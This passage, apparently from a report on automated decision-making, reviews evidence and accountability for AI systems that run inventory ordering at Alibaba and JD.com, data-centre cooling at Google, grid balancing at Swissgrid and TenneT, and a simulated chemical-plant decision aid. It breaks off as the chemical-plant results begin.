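Alibaba's early reinforcement learning was hard to maintain. It needed a separate model for each group of similar products and a dedicated team of scientists, so much of the range stayed on conventional software that forecast demand and then calculated an order. In June 2023, according to a timeline from Xie and colleagues, work began on a replacement called DeepStock, which uses one policy for every product. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe how it arrives at an order:

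1. The system collects data on a product at one warehouse, including its supplier, lead time, profit margin and coming promotions, plus the stock on hand and on the way.
2. A neural network turns these data into five weights. Four apply to measures of demand (recent sales, longer-run sales, a near forecast and a longer one), and the fifth is a constant.
3. The system multiplies each measure by its weight and adds up the results, which gives a target stock level.
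4. It subtracts the stock it already has, including deliveries on the way, and orders the difference.

The last step is an old rule from inventory theory called a base-stock policy:

order = max(target − stock on hand and on the way, 0).

For example, a product might have recent sales of 100 a week, longer-run sales of 80, a near-term forecast of 120 and a longer-term forecast of 90. If the network sets the weights at 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the constant at zero, the target is 50 + 40 + 120 + 90 = 300 units.

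| Stock on hand and on the way | Order |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 |
| 120 | 180 |
| 280 | 20 |
| 600 | 0 |

If the target is 300 units, a warehouse that already has 600 can't order more. A network that proposed order quantities directly would have to learn this from experience, and until it did, it might order another 300.

However, the rule can't guarantee small orders when stock is high, because the network also uses the stock level to set the target. It could learn to raise the target to 900 whenever stock is 600, and the system would then still order 300. Columbia Business School, where one of the authors teaches, says the systems "were forced to respect basic inventory logic". Xie and colleagues write more cautiously that the structure "discourages" large orders when stock is high, without restricting what the network can learn. Because the structure isn't an operating limit, a company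 that wants to rule out such an order has to add a separate cap.

Training replays 90 days of past demand for tens of thousands of products and scores the results. Alibaba finds the newsvendor's two costs hard to measure, so it instead uses the stock-out rate (the share of days that end with a product sold out) and the turnover time (how long a unit stays in stock on average). In one published test, a 1% reduction in the stock-out rate was worth about two days of turnover time. This trade-off is a business judgement, as the cost ratio was.

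In that test, the same learning method without the base-stock rule and the demand weights had a stock-out rate 10.1 percentage points higher and a turnover time about six days longer. This was after ten rounds of tuning, each of which took about a day.

### Measured effects at Alibaba and JD.com

By October 2025, DeepStock managed restocking for all the products whose stock Alibaba itself owns on Tmall. That is more than 100,000 products at about 20 warehouses, or over one million product-warehouse combinations. Xie and colleagues report its effects in stages:

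| Period and products | Compared with | Stock-out rate | Turnover time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024, 10% of imported products | Change in the other 90% | Down 0.83% | Down 9.53 days |
| April 2025, all imported products | Simulation of the old software | No clear change | Down 1 day |
| April 2025, 87% of domestic products | Simulation of the old software | No clear change | Down 2 days |
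| July–August 2025, imported products | Same months of 2024 | Not noticeably worse | Down 20% |

The pilot's figure of 9.53 days overstates the system's effect because Alibaba picked products with serious inventory problems, and products picked at their worst tend to improve whatever anyone does. The April figures are a better guide to the whole range, although they depend on a simulation of what the old software would have done. Assuming an inventory of 5 billion yuan, Alibaba estimates that DeepStock freed 350 million yuan of stock and saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. These results all compare DeepStock with older software, so they don't show whether removing human overrides helps. The Tmall Mart study is still the main evidence on that question.

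JD.com, a rival Chinese retailer, ran a smaller test in September 2025 on 331 snack products in 3,899 product-warehouse combinations, again comparing a new method with the company's existing algorithm (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *ORPR*). Turnover time was 5.27 days shorter than for similar products, and the in-stock rate was 2.29% higher. After adjusting for differences between the two groups a year earlier, these gains fall to 4.07 days and 0.47%, so much of the difference in availability may have predated the test.

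JD.com's managers chose products with a high "automation rate", which is much the same as high adherence, so the test covered products where people seldom intervened. In a separate case study of a big promotion, the model's orders were too cautious until the researchers trained it further on a small set of decisions made by experts. Stock-out costs were then 17.6% below those of JD.com's existing system, compared with 14% before the extra training. The experts still influenced the promotion orders, but through decisions they had made beforehand.

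Company staff wrote much of this evidence. Alibaba employed three of the four people who wrote the Tmall Mart study and three of the seven who wrote DeepStock, and JD.com employed six of the nine who wrote its study. Insiders can run tests that no university could arrange, and nothing suggests that they misreported the results. But the companies chose which products to test and which results to release, and a failed trial might never have been published. Xie and colleagues say they left out many details for confidentiality. They have published the code for their experiments on artificial data, so outsiders can check whether the base-stock rule helps training, but not whether it caused the two-day fall in Tmall's stock.

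### Who answers for an order nobody approved

In 2021, Tmall's buyers still did most of the work that depended on other people. They concentrated on the top-selling products, and also handled goods with frequent promotions or price changes, which required coordination with marketing. They still dealt with suppliers, who may share information that no model contains and might find it "weird", in Xin's word, not to deal with a person. Removing that person may also raise wholesale prices. *AI and Procurement*, a study of automated buyers, found that suppliers quoted their highest wholesale prices to buyers that were automated but not smart.

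The case for leaving fast sellers to people has weakened since then. DeepStock also covers them and reduced turnover time by about four days for the fastest-selling domestic products, compared with 0.64 days for the slowest. Xie and colleagues don't say whether buyers can still change DeepStock's orders, so some orders may not be final even though it covers every product.

Tmall's buyers still deal with suppliers but can no longer place orders. This is awkward because private information seems to have made some human changes profitable at the car-parts chains. Suppose a supplier tells a buyer that a factory will close for a month. If the buyer can enter the closure in the system but doesn't bother, the buyer is responsible for the resulting shortage. If there is nowhere to enter it, the fault lies with whoever removed the override without providing another way to use what buyers know.

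Having a person approve each order wouldn't restore much accountability. Alibaba typically reviews a product's stock every four or seven days, so a million combinations require roughly 140,000 to 250,000 decisions a day. Approving them at ten seconds each would take 50 to 90 people working full-time, and ten seconds isn't enough time to find out about a factory closure.

Accountability has to follow the decisions that people still make. Imagine that the system sets the target at 900 when 600 units are in stock, and the 300 it orders never sell. No one approved the order, but several people could have caused it:

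| What went wrong | Who should explain it |
| --- | --- |
| A cancelled promotion stayed in the data | The marketing staff who maintain the calendar |
| The objective put too much weight on avoiding stock-outs | The managers who set the service level |
| The latest training data covered an unusual 90 days | The team that released the new version |
| The network learned to raise targets when stock was high | The scientists who chose the structure, and whoever decided against a cap |

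These decisions are far fewer than a buyer's, but each has a much wider effect. When managers change their goals for service or turnover in Alibaba's operating system, the weights in DeepStock's objective change automatically. A manager who asks for slightly better availability is therefore influencing orders across the whole range, though they may not feel that they are ordering anything. Since Alibaba values a reduction of one or two days in turnover time at 350 million yuan, a mistaken increase of the same size would tie up a comparable sum. Such a change should have a named owner and a written reason, much as a large purchase does.

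JD.com's method makes it harder to tell who is responsible for the trade-off between lost sales and turnover. Its software searches for a limit on lost sales that reproduces the company's existing turnover, then trains the model on the resulting decisions. Zhao and colleagues count it as an advantage that nobody has to specify the weights. That saves work, but it carries over the trade-off from past practice, so if customers later complain of empty shelves, there may be no manager who ever chose that trade-off. Someone should at least have to approve the limit the software finds.

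Someone should also be responsible for the design of the simulation. The Tmall Mart algorithm did well in lockdowns because it modelled how suppliers react to large orders. In the published version of DeepStock's training, every order arrives in full after a fixed lead time, whatever its size. Xie and colleagues warn that performance may suffer if lead times vary a lot, though they argue that easier training is worth the simplification. They may well be right in ordinary months. But the people who accepted this weakness can't call it unforeseeable if another lockdown disrupts supplies. They have a continuing duty to watch lead times and step in when the assumption fails.

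An investigator would find DeepStock easier to examine than a network that produced only order quantities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* describes its structure as one "that operators can read". Anyone with the five weights can recompute the target of 300 and see which forecast contributed most. It is much harder to establish why the network produced those weights, since Alibaba's networks can have billions of parameters. The company can therefore show the arithmetic behind an order but may still be unable to give the kind of reason a buyer could have given.

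The papers on DeepStock and JD.com's model report measurements of stock but almost nothing about the surrounding organisation. Alibaba aims to retrain its policy every month and a half, but Xie and colleagues don't name a role that signs off each new version or can suspend a product's orders when they look wrong. They also don't say how the company now judges its buyers. A buyer whose bonus still depends on availability, but who can no longer change an order, would bear the consequences of other people's decisions. Alibaba may have dealt with this internally, and a paper about learning methods isn't an obvious place to report it. Another retailer that copied the published system would have to work out these arrangements for itself.

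## Data-centre cooling at Google and grid balancing at Swissgrid

Engineers at Google and Swissgrid, the company that runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, no longer approve each action the software takes, but they still supervise it, unlike Alibaba's buyers, who lost the power to change an order. Both companies first used the software to advise engineers and later gave it direct control, largely because acting on the advice took too much effort. Both also developed their software in-house, so no vendor contract complicates the question of who is responsible for the results.

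### Google's cooling system

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to remove. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would keep the data centre within operating limits.

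Google tested the software at a working data centre by switching its recommendations on and off. Cooling energy fell by 40%, and PUE overhead (the part of PUE above 1) fell by 15%. The site's total electricity use falls by much less. At a PUE of 1.12, for example, cutting the overhead by 15% lowers PUE to about 1.10 and saves 1.6% of the site's electricity.

Operators told the developers that they had learned some better practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that it could, and that the software was already controlling the cooling at several data centres.

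Every five minutes, software in the cloud reads the data centre's sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature. The software discards actions that it has low confidence in or that would break a safety constraint, then picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. It sends that action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a separate set of constraints and then carries it out.

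The data centre's operators define the safety constraints for the first check. Google also deliberately kept the software to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, which gave up some savings for the sake of safety, and planned to widen the range later. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

| When it applies | Mechanism |
| --- | --- |
| Before an action | The software estimates its uncertainty and drops low-confidence actions |
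| Before an action | The cloud software and the local system both check the action |
| During operation | Continuous monitoring for breaches of the safety constraints |
| During operation | Constant communication between the cloud software and the plant |
| After a breach | Automatic switch to a neutral state |
| During a switch | Smooth transfer, to prevent sudden changes |
| After leaving AI control | Conventional rules run the plant |
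| At any time | A human override takes precedence over the software |

Only the override depends on someone noticing a problem at the time. The operators' main influence comes earlier, when they write the constraints.

The savings under direct control grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. Google measured them as the reduction in power needed per unit of cooling, compared with performance before AI control. The 40% saving from the software's advice came from an on/off test at a single site, so these figures don't show that direct control saved less. Gamble and Gao credit the growth to extra data, but some of the growth may be seasonal. Their graph covers less than a full year, and one operator praised the software for using winter conditions to produce unusually cold water.

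Data Centre Magazine (2026) wrote in January that Google's system makes recommendations that operators review and implement, with plans for more automation. This describes the 2016 arrangement, and the article's savings figures also date from 2016. Google announced in 2018 that direct control had replaced recommendations carried out by people. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a paper from DeepMind, Google and a building-systems company, also refers to software "controlling" the cooling in Google's data centres. Google could have gone back to recommendations since then, but the magazine reports no such change, so direct control is the better-supported description.

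### Trials in two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues tested a similar method at two cooling plants with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Cooling demand changes more in such buildings than in a data centre because people come and go.

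Every five minutes the software had about a minute to choose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It generated about 100,000 combinations that satisfied the fixed limits on settings. For each one it predicted the energy use and 24 sensor readings that also had limits. Ten neural networks made every prediction separately, and the spread between them (their standard deviation) gave a measure of uncertainty. For an upper limit, the software kept an action only if

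predicted reading + spread ≤ limit.

Suppose the upper limit for the supply water is 45°F, or about 7°C. One action has a predicted temperature of 44.5°F with a spread of 0.3°F, and another has 44.3°F with a spread of 0.9°F. The software adds the spread to the prediction, so it keeps the first action at 44.8°F and rejects the second at 45.2°F, even though the second has a lower predicted temperature.

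The researchers chose how much of the spread to add as a margin. If the spread measures the error accurately and errors follow a normal distribution, an action that only just meets this margin would still break the limit about one time in six. Doubling the margin would reduce that to about one in 44 but use more energy. An engineer who sets a limit of 45°F therefore also needs to know the margin, because it determines how likely the system is to break the limit.

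To measure savings, the researchers alternated daily between the new software and the plant's existing rule-based controller for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outside temperatures and cooling loads. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports savings of 9% on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use complex. Both controllers usually stayed within the limits and broke them at similar rates.

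This is stronger evidence than Google's comparison with past performance, though the savings are smaller. The existing rules were also hard to beat, because the project had tuned them before the test. But the software saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, since machines running near capacity leave fewer choices, so a three-month test in a mild season can't establish the saving over a whole year.

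### Writing the limits in advance

Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a limit, but they found it much harder to list every limit beforehand in a form that software could use, because they had never needed to. Together with Trane and the researchers, they arrived at 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings.

Some of these limits conflicted, and at times they ruled out every possible action, so control went back to the existing rules. The team also relaxed some limits that forbade the new software to take steps the existing controller already took. A limit has to work in situations that nobody has thought of yet, whereas approving a recommendation requires a judgement about only one situation. If a machine fails because no limit protected it, it would be unfair to put all the blame on the facility manager, who knew the plant but knew less than the researchers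 about how an optimiser exploits a gap in the limits.

The team also used engineers' knowledge to test the software. Early versions predicted energy use well from the weather and the load but hadn't learned the effects of their own actions, because the old controller had rarely varied its settings. Forecast accuracy alone couldn't reveal this flaw, so the team wrote tests from known relationships, for example that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. The average score on these tests became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model. The software retrained every day, so engineers could hardly have examined each version by hand.

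### Balancing the Swiss grid

Electricity generation and consumption must match at all times to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. Suppliers and traders belong to balance groups, which submit schedules in advance, but a cloudy afternoon or a power-station fault can cause actual generation or consumption to differ from the schedule. Swissgrid covers the difference by paying power plants to produce more or less, and calls this balancing energy "control energy".

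Swissgrid can choose between two main kinds of balancing energy. Secondary energy responds quickly and automatically, while tertiary energy responds more slowly and must be specifically called on. According to Swissgrid's project description, *Optimizer Autopilot*, the control room uses tertiary energy first and keeps secondary energy for critical situations. Tertiary energy is also cheaper. *Potenza di regolazione ed energia di regolazione 2025* (2026), a report from the Swiss electricity regulator ElCom, puts the average cost in 2025 at 145 francs per megawatt-hour for extra tertiary energy and 313 francs for extra secondary energy.

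Someone at Swissgrid has to call tertiary energy before knowing how large the imbalance will be. Suppose the forecast shows a shortfall of 150 megawatts over the next quarter-hour, or 37.5 megawatt-hours. If Swissgrid calls tertiary energy and the shortfall doesn't happen, the grid has a surplus, which secondary energy has to remove at an average cost of 195 francs per megawatt-hour.

| | Call tertiary energy | Leave it to secondary energy |
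| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortfall happens | 5,440 francs | 11,740 francs |
| Shortfall doesn't happen | 12,750 francs | 0 |

If p is the probability of the shortfall, the two choices cost the same when

313p = 145 + 195(1 − p),

which gives a p of about 67%. At these average prices, Swissgrid should make the call only if it is at least two-thirds sure. Real decisions are harder because the size of the imbalance varies and prices can rise to thousands of euros.

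Swissgrid's Optimizer, which grew out of several master's theses, forecasts the imbalance on the grid and selects the cheapest suitable energy. In *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an article on Swissgrid's website, Steiner recounts that the control room was sceptical of the first prototype. Operators had been balancing the grid for decades, so "why should a machine suddenly be able to do it better?" They hardly used the tool, partly because it took so much time.

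Swissgrid then brought in interns to help in the control room and raise the usage rate, since the effort was too much for operators who also had to run the grid. This made economic sense for the company, which later estimated that the software saved about €20 million in 2025. Even averaged over all 35,040 quarter-hours of the year, that is about €570 per quarter-hour, or €2,300 an hour, far more than an intern costs.

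However, the interns' job was to get people to use the tool more, which isn't the same as checking whether its recommendations were good. Steiner doesn't say whether they could reject one. If they mainly passed recommendations on, the system was still advisory in form, but the interns added little judgement. The project team also aimed to make the usage rate as high as possible, and between January and May 2025 it put an automated version, the Optimizer Autopilot, into operation.

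Steiner describes this version as fully automatic. Swissgrid (2026) says more precisely in its annual results that the software activates energy automatically "up to a certain threshold". People presumably still decide on larger activations, but Swissgrid hasn't published the threshold.

### What the Optimizer saved

The €20 million is Swissgrid's own estimate. Its chairman and chief executive, Bult and Zumwald, in *Swissgrid is ready for the energy future*, write of "tens of millions of francs", which sounds like more. In January, Swissgrid (2026) reported that activations of secondary energy had fallen by 22% in the first ten months of 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, and credited the software with part of the fall. ElCom's figures for the full years show the same shift:

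| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secondary energy | 339 GWh | 259 GWh |
| Tertiary energy | 772 GWh | 902 GWh |
| Cost of secondary energy | 111.9 million francs | 67.4 million francs |
| Cost of tertiary energy | 128.8 million francs | 109.9 million francs |

The Optimizer should lead Swissgrid to use more tertiary energy and less secondary energy, so the volumes support Swissgrid's account. The costs support it less clearly. Total costs fell by about 63 million francs, but they would still have fallen by about 58 million if Swissgrid had bought the 2024 volumes at the average prices of 2025. The change in volumes therefore directly explains only about 5 million of the fall.

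The estimate of €20 million could still be right, because Swissgrid calls the cheapest offers first, so needing less secondary energy also avoids the most expensive offers and lowers the average price. But other changes could also have lowered prices. In 2025, the industry introduced a price cap of €1,000 per megawatt-hour on some secondary energy, and ElCom found that the cap had lowered the highest offers. Wholesale conditions and solar forecasts also changed. Without a better comparison, nobody outside Swissgrid can tell how much the software saved.

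*Meeting BGM Expertengruppe 2026* (Egli, 2026), a set of slides from Swissgrid and ElCom staff, reports a fall of up to 75% in monthly balancing costs early in 2026. But a new pricing system that rewards balance groups for helping to stabilise the grid had started on 1 January, so the 2026 results won't settle how the Optimizer affected costs. Alternating the Optimizer with the old procedure from day to day, as in the commercial buildings, would give much better evidence, though Swissgrid might not want to give up the savings on days when it used the old procedure.

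### Three expensive days

Average savings can hide bad decisions on particular days. In *Besondere Ereignisse in der Regelzone Schweiz im Jahr 2025* (2026), the regulator ElCom examined ten extreme events and raised questions about the Optimizer in three of them.

On the morning of 3 February, Switzerland was short of electricity by only 86 megawatts on average, but secondary and tertiary energy ran in opposite directions, each at more than 200 megawatts. The price of imbalances rose above €3,000 per megawatt-hour, partly because the supply of secondary energy had dipped that morning. ElCom asks to what extent the Optimizer had performed badly.

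Opposing calls can result from a sound decision. In the example above, calling tertiary energy is right because a shortfall is 70% likely, even though secondary energy would have to offset it three times in ten. The events of 2 March are harder to justify. Solar output was below forecast until about one o'clock and then rose above it. Calls for extra tertiary energy continued even though the country now had a surplus, so around 300 megawatts of secondary energy had to remove the surplus. ElCom thinks the Optimizer may have played a part, and recommends developing it further to reduce opposing and costly calls.

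Both days fell within the months when Swissgrid was introducing the automated version. ElCom doesn't establish whether an operator followed a recommendation or the software called for the energy itself. The cost is the same either way, but who is accountable depends on the answer. An operator who kept calling for extra energy after the sun came out should explain why, if they could see the change. If the software did it, the people who decided how quickly it should respond to new weather data have to explain. Swissgrid can tell which happened only if it recorded whether an operator or the software made each call.

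The third case concerns the Optimizer's objective. On 6 September, France called 400 megawatts of balancing energy from Switzerland, drawing on the same pool of tertiary offers as Swissgrid. The price reached €6,826 per megawatt-hour, the highest of the year. ElCom mainly blames the combination of French and Swiss demand. But it warns that if the Optimizer does not account for such foreign calls, choosing tertiary energy can create costs that its objective leaves out and that consumers pay. The people who wrote and approved the objective would be responsible for that omission, and no operator watching the screen could fairly be blamed for it.

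Bad data can also come from outside Swissgrid. According to Egli, balance groups often reported internal trades late or not at all, which distorted the data that the Optimizer received every quarter-hour. Since 23 June 2026, trades recorded by the power exchange have taken precedence where they differ from the balance groups' reports. A balance group that reports late is in much the same position as a marketing department that forgets to enter a promotion.

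Swissgrid passes the cost of balancing energy on to the balance groups, and suppliers include it in their tariffs, so Swissgrid doesn't bear most of the cost of a bad decision. This makes ElCom's review of individual events important, because the customers who pay cannot tell when a poor forecast or an incomplete objective has raised their bills.

### How much control the engineers keep

Gamble and Gao write that Google's operators are "always in control". This is convincing as a statement about stopping the software, because operators can leave AI control whenever they like, and the plant then runs on conventional rules.

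It is less convincing as a statement about individual actions. A five-minute cycle produces 288 decisions a day. Checking each for two minutes would take almost ten hours and bring back work the operators had wanted to be rid of. Realistically, they can watch temperatures and alarms and step in when something looks wrong.

Engineers need to be able to recognise a wrong setting. In the commercial trials, the software set a chiller to 47°F although the limit for the supply water was 45°F. This was correct, because the chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher than the one that measured the supply. An engineer who saw only the two numbers might have stopped the software unnecessarily or, after a few such cases, might have learned to ignore settings that were too high. Showing the sensor difference next to the setting would help prevent both mistakes.

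The software in these trials also experimented. In about 5% of its decisions, or some 14 times on each full day in control, it favoured promising actions with uncertain results, to learn from them. An operator can't tell such an experiment from a mistake unless the screen labels it. Google's data-centre system may also experiment, since Luo and colleagues describe the two methods as similar, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count that system as confirmed reinforcement learning. Whoever allows live experiments on a plant should be accountable for them, even if each one stays within the limits.

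Swissgrid makes the weaker claim that operators "maintain an overview". Steiner explains that they regularly check and categorise the results. These checks can improve the software, but they come too late to prevent the calls being checked. Swissgrid's reasons for automating also count against close supervision. If operators have hardly any time for analysis, and the problem exceeds human capacity in real time, they can't work out the best call themselves to compare with the software's.

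They may not need to, because some errors are easier to spot than to avoid. An alarm could sound whenever secondary and tertiary energy run in opposite directions at more than 100 megawatts each for two quarter-hours in a row. An operator could then look at the weather and suspend further tertiary calls without solving the whole optimisation problem. The engineers who set the threshold would have to balance missed errors against false alarms, and could use the records from 2025 to do so.

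If people still make the calls above Swissgrid's threshold, they may get many of the hardest ones. Half of the balancing costs in 2025 arose in about 7.5% of quarter-hours. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation tends to leave people with the tasks designers couldn't automate and take away the routine work that kept them in practice. An operator who rarely calls tertiary energy on ordinary days may be slower to do it well on a difficult one. Swissgrid could have operators balance the grid by hand on some quiet days and treat the lost savings as a training cost.

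How much an operator is to blame for not intervening depends on these arrangements. An operator who ignores a clear alarm for an hour has failed at a task they could have done, but one who misses a single odd setting among 288 probably hasn't, even if the override button was within reach all day.

In the commercial trials, the software handed back control automatically if it broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted action. The researchers or Trane could also turn it off if a recommendation made them uncomfortable, but after a manual shutdown only Trane could restart it, using a manual switch. This rule was sensible because either party could stop the software without proving a fault, and it then stayed off until a company that knew the plant decided to restart it. Swissgrid's public descriptions don't mention a comparable switch, though a control room is unlikely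 to run without one.

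## Advice to control-room operators: TenneT and a simulated chemical plant

TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. Its GridOptions tool leaves more decisions to people than Swissgrid's Optimizer, which activates some balancing energy by itself. GridOptions works out several ways to relieve overloaded lines in part of the Dutch grid. An operator decides whether to use one of them and arranges any switching.

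### Relieving an overloaded line

Congestion occurs when a line or transformer would have to carry more power than it safely can. If an overloaded line disconnects, its power shifts to other lines, which may also overload, and in the worst case the failures spread and cause a blackout. Operators therefore check the grid both in its normal state and after the loss of any single element, such as a line.

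Congestion has grown in a part of TenneT's 110-kilovolt grid where cheap land attracts solar parks. Across the Netherlands, it has led to postponed maintenance and refusals of new connections. TenneT can pay power stations to change their output, but this gets expensive. It can also reroute power at almost no cost by switching equipment in substations.

Lines meet at a substation on metal bars called busbars. A switch called a busbar coupler joins two of these bars, and opening it splits the substation into two separate junctions. Suppose two solar parks feed 90 and 60 megawatts into a substation, and two lines connect it to a town. If the short line has half the impedance (opposition to alternating current) of the long one, it takes twice as much power, so the lines carry 100 and 50 megawatts. If each can carry only 95, the short line is overloaded. The operator can open the coupler so that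 the larger park feeds only the short line and the smaller park only the long one. The lines then carry 90 and 60 megawatts, and neither park has to reduce its output.

But the larger park now has only one route to the town. GridOptions excludes splits this crude by requiring at least two connections on each busbar and rejecting any arrangement in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid.

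### How GridOptions finds its strategies

The first version covered nine substations and planned one day ahead, with at most three couplers open at once. There are 129 ways to choose one, two or three of the nine substations. If each could be split in ten ways, there would be almost 88,000 arrangements, or more than two million if each hour of the day is counted separately. Operators can't try these by hand, so they tend to rely on the few they know.

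A strategy specifies the arrangement for every hour of the day. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how the software finds strategies:

1. It estimates the power flows for every permitted arrangement and hour, with all equipment working and after each single failure.
2. It drops arrangements that overload a line. From the rest it keeps those that stay within limits for the longest stretches, while making sure that every hour has several to choose from.
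3. It treats the day as a route from one hour's arrangement to the next. Each step has a cost, and the cheapest route is a strategy. The software repeats this search with many different sets of costs.
4. It groups the strategies by the substations they use and keeps the best in each group on each objective, which leaves about 20 to 30.
5. It checks these with a more exact calculation in TenneT's regular grid software and shows the results in a table.

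The cost in step 3 is a weighted sum of five objectives. Two concern the loading of lines, in normal operation and after a failure. The other three keep the plan simple, with few switching times, few open couplers and small changes at each switch. The weights determine which strategy comes out best. Suppose the choice is between these:

| Strategy | Peak loading | Switching operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
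| Leave all couplers closed | 108% | 0 |
| Switch two substations in the morning | 96% | 2 |
| Switch in the morning, at noon and in the evening | 88% | 6 |

An optimiser that gave only one recommendation might minimise

score = peak loading + w × (switching operations),

where w is the number of percentage points of loading that one operation is worth. If w is below 2, the plan with six operations wins. Between 2 and 6, the morning switch wins. Above 6, the software would leave the couplers closed and accept an overload. Somebody would have to set w in advance, and the operator might never see it. GridOptions instead draws many sets of weights at random and shows the resulting strategies side by side, so the operator makes the trade-off on the day and can explain it afterwards.

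Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20% compared with no switching. They also found a significant improvement over the strategies operators usually consider, but didn't publish figures for it. The calculations depend on forecasts for the next day, and they left checking the strategies against actual conditions for future work.

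### Several options instead of one recommendation

The designers chose to show several options partly because operators may have information that wasn't available when the software ran. For example, an operator who hears that a crew is working in one substation needs a plan that uses another, so the software looks for strategies that score well and differ from each other. The screen also marks equipment that nobody can switch remotely.

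The other reason is that operators who can only accept or reject a recommendation may get used to accepting, or may reject it and have nothing to put in its place. GridOptions follows an approach that the computer scientist Tim Miller calls evaluative AI, in which software presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the person to weigh it. The designers say this makes operators less likely to rely on the software too much or too little.

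That is plausible, but a longer list doesn't protect operators from an error that affects every option. All the strategies come from the same grid model and forecasts, so if the solar forecast is badly wrong, all 30 rows of the table will be wrong in the same way, and comparing them won't reveal it. An operator in a hurry can also choose the top row every time, which is much the same as accepting a single recommendation.

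TenneT's operators have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can use it, so a new set every evening would have overwhelmed them. The full search also took too long. In the first deployment, they therefore saw a fixed shortlist, with new calculations each day of how well each strategy would work. The developers update the list less often, for example monthly, after going through new strategies with the operators.

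This is sensible, but whoever compiles the shortlist makes part of the decision in advance, and is responsible for that part if the list leaves out the only good strategy for an unusual day.

### The evaluation with eight senior operators

All eight senior operators who used GridOptions took part in its evaluation, one at a time in the control room. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports that each answered a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. Three then used the tool freely on broader tasks and rated its usability and their workload.

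| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |

Task success here means that operators could find their way through the screens, not that they chose a good strategy. The workload score of zero probably reflects the low pressure of the test more than the workload on a difficult evening in the control room. The researchers had picked two of the three operators for their excellent results in the first round, though the third, who had done less well, gave similar ratings.

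The trust score is more informative because it covers the whole group. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but positive about their potential. For people responsible for a power grid, moderate trust may be better than a score of 95.

The evaluation didn't include any poor advice, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether operators would catch an error. They used the tool as its designers expected, except that they sometimes skipped the drawings of the exact switching actions because they already knew them. This saves time when the shortlist of strategies is fixed, but if someone changed a strategy on the list, operators who skipped the drawing might miss the change.

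A better test would plant errors, such as a strategy calculated with a line that is out for maintenance. Eight operators are enough to find an obvious weakness but too few to rule one out. Even if all eight caught one planted error, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. If each operator faced ten different errors and caught them all, that upper bound would fall below 4%, provided the trials were independent.

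### A decision model for a chemical plant

The TenneT evaluation also had no comparison group, so it can't show what difference the tool makes. Researchers in Dublin, Turin and elsewhere compared people with and without AI support in the simulated control room of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The simulator has 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested three disturbances:

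- The automatic pressure control of a methanol tank fails, so the operator has to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup, which starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power until it is running.
- A temperature control fails. The operator has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague makes repairs on site.

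The AI support uses an influence diagram, a model that links the available actions, the uncertain facts and the costs of possible outcomes. The researchers built it largely from the plant's physical equations, and it predicts up to ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps. It detects faults from combinations of readings that rarely occur together. For example, automatic mode is normal and a low nitrogen flow is possible, but a low flow in automatic mode suggests that something has broken.

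The model then compares actions by their expected cost:

expected cost = sum over faults of (probability of the fault × cost of the action if that fault is present).

As an illustration, suppose the fault is either in the automatic control or in the nitrogen supply. Setting the flow by hand solves a control fault at no cost. If the supply has failed, manual control still leaves a 5% chance of wrecking the tank, a $1 million loss, so the expected cost is $50,000. Switching to the backup works in both cases but costs $15,000 in lost production.

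| Probability that the supply has failed | Set the flow by hand | Switch to the backup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 90% | $45,000 | $15,000 |

At first the software would recommend setting the flow by hand. If the flow stayed low, a supply fault would become much more likely, and the software would recommend the backup instead. The real software changed its diagnosis in the same way during the second disturbance.

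An influence diagram works with ranges, so it might recommend a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, supplies an exact value, such as 5.6. The operator sees this value only if it lies inside the recommended range, and otherwise sees just the range. This is a good use of a model people can inspect to restrain one they can't, but it gives no protection if the range is wrong.

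### Faster, but not clearly safer

Mietkiewicz and colleagues recruited 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. All had written procedures on a screen, and 25 of them also had the AI's recommendations. The average times, in seconds, come from 21 people in each group:

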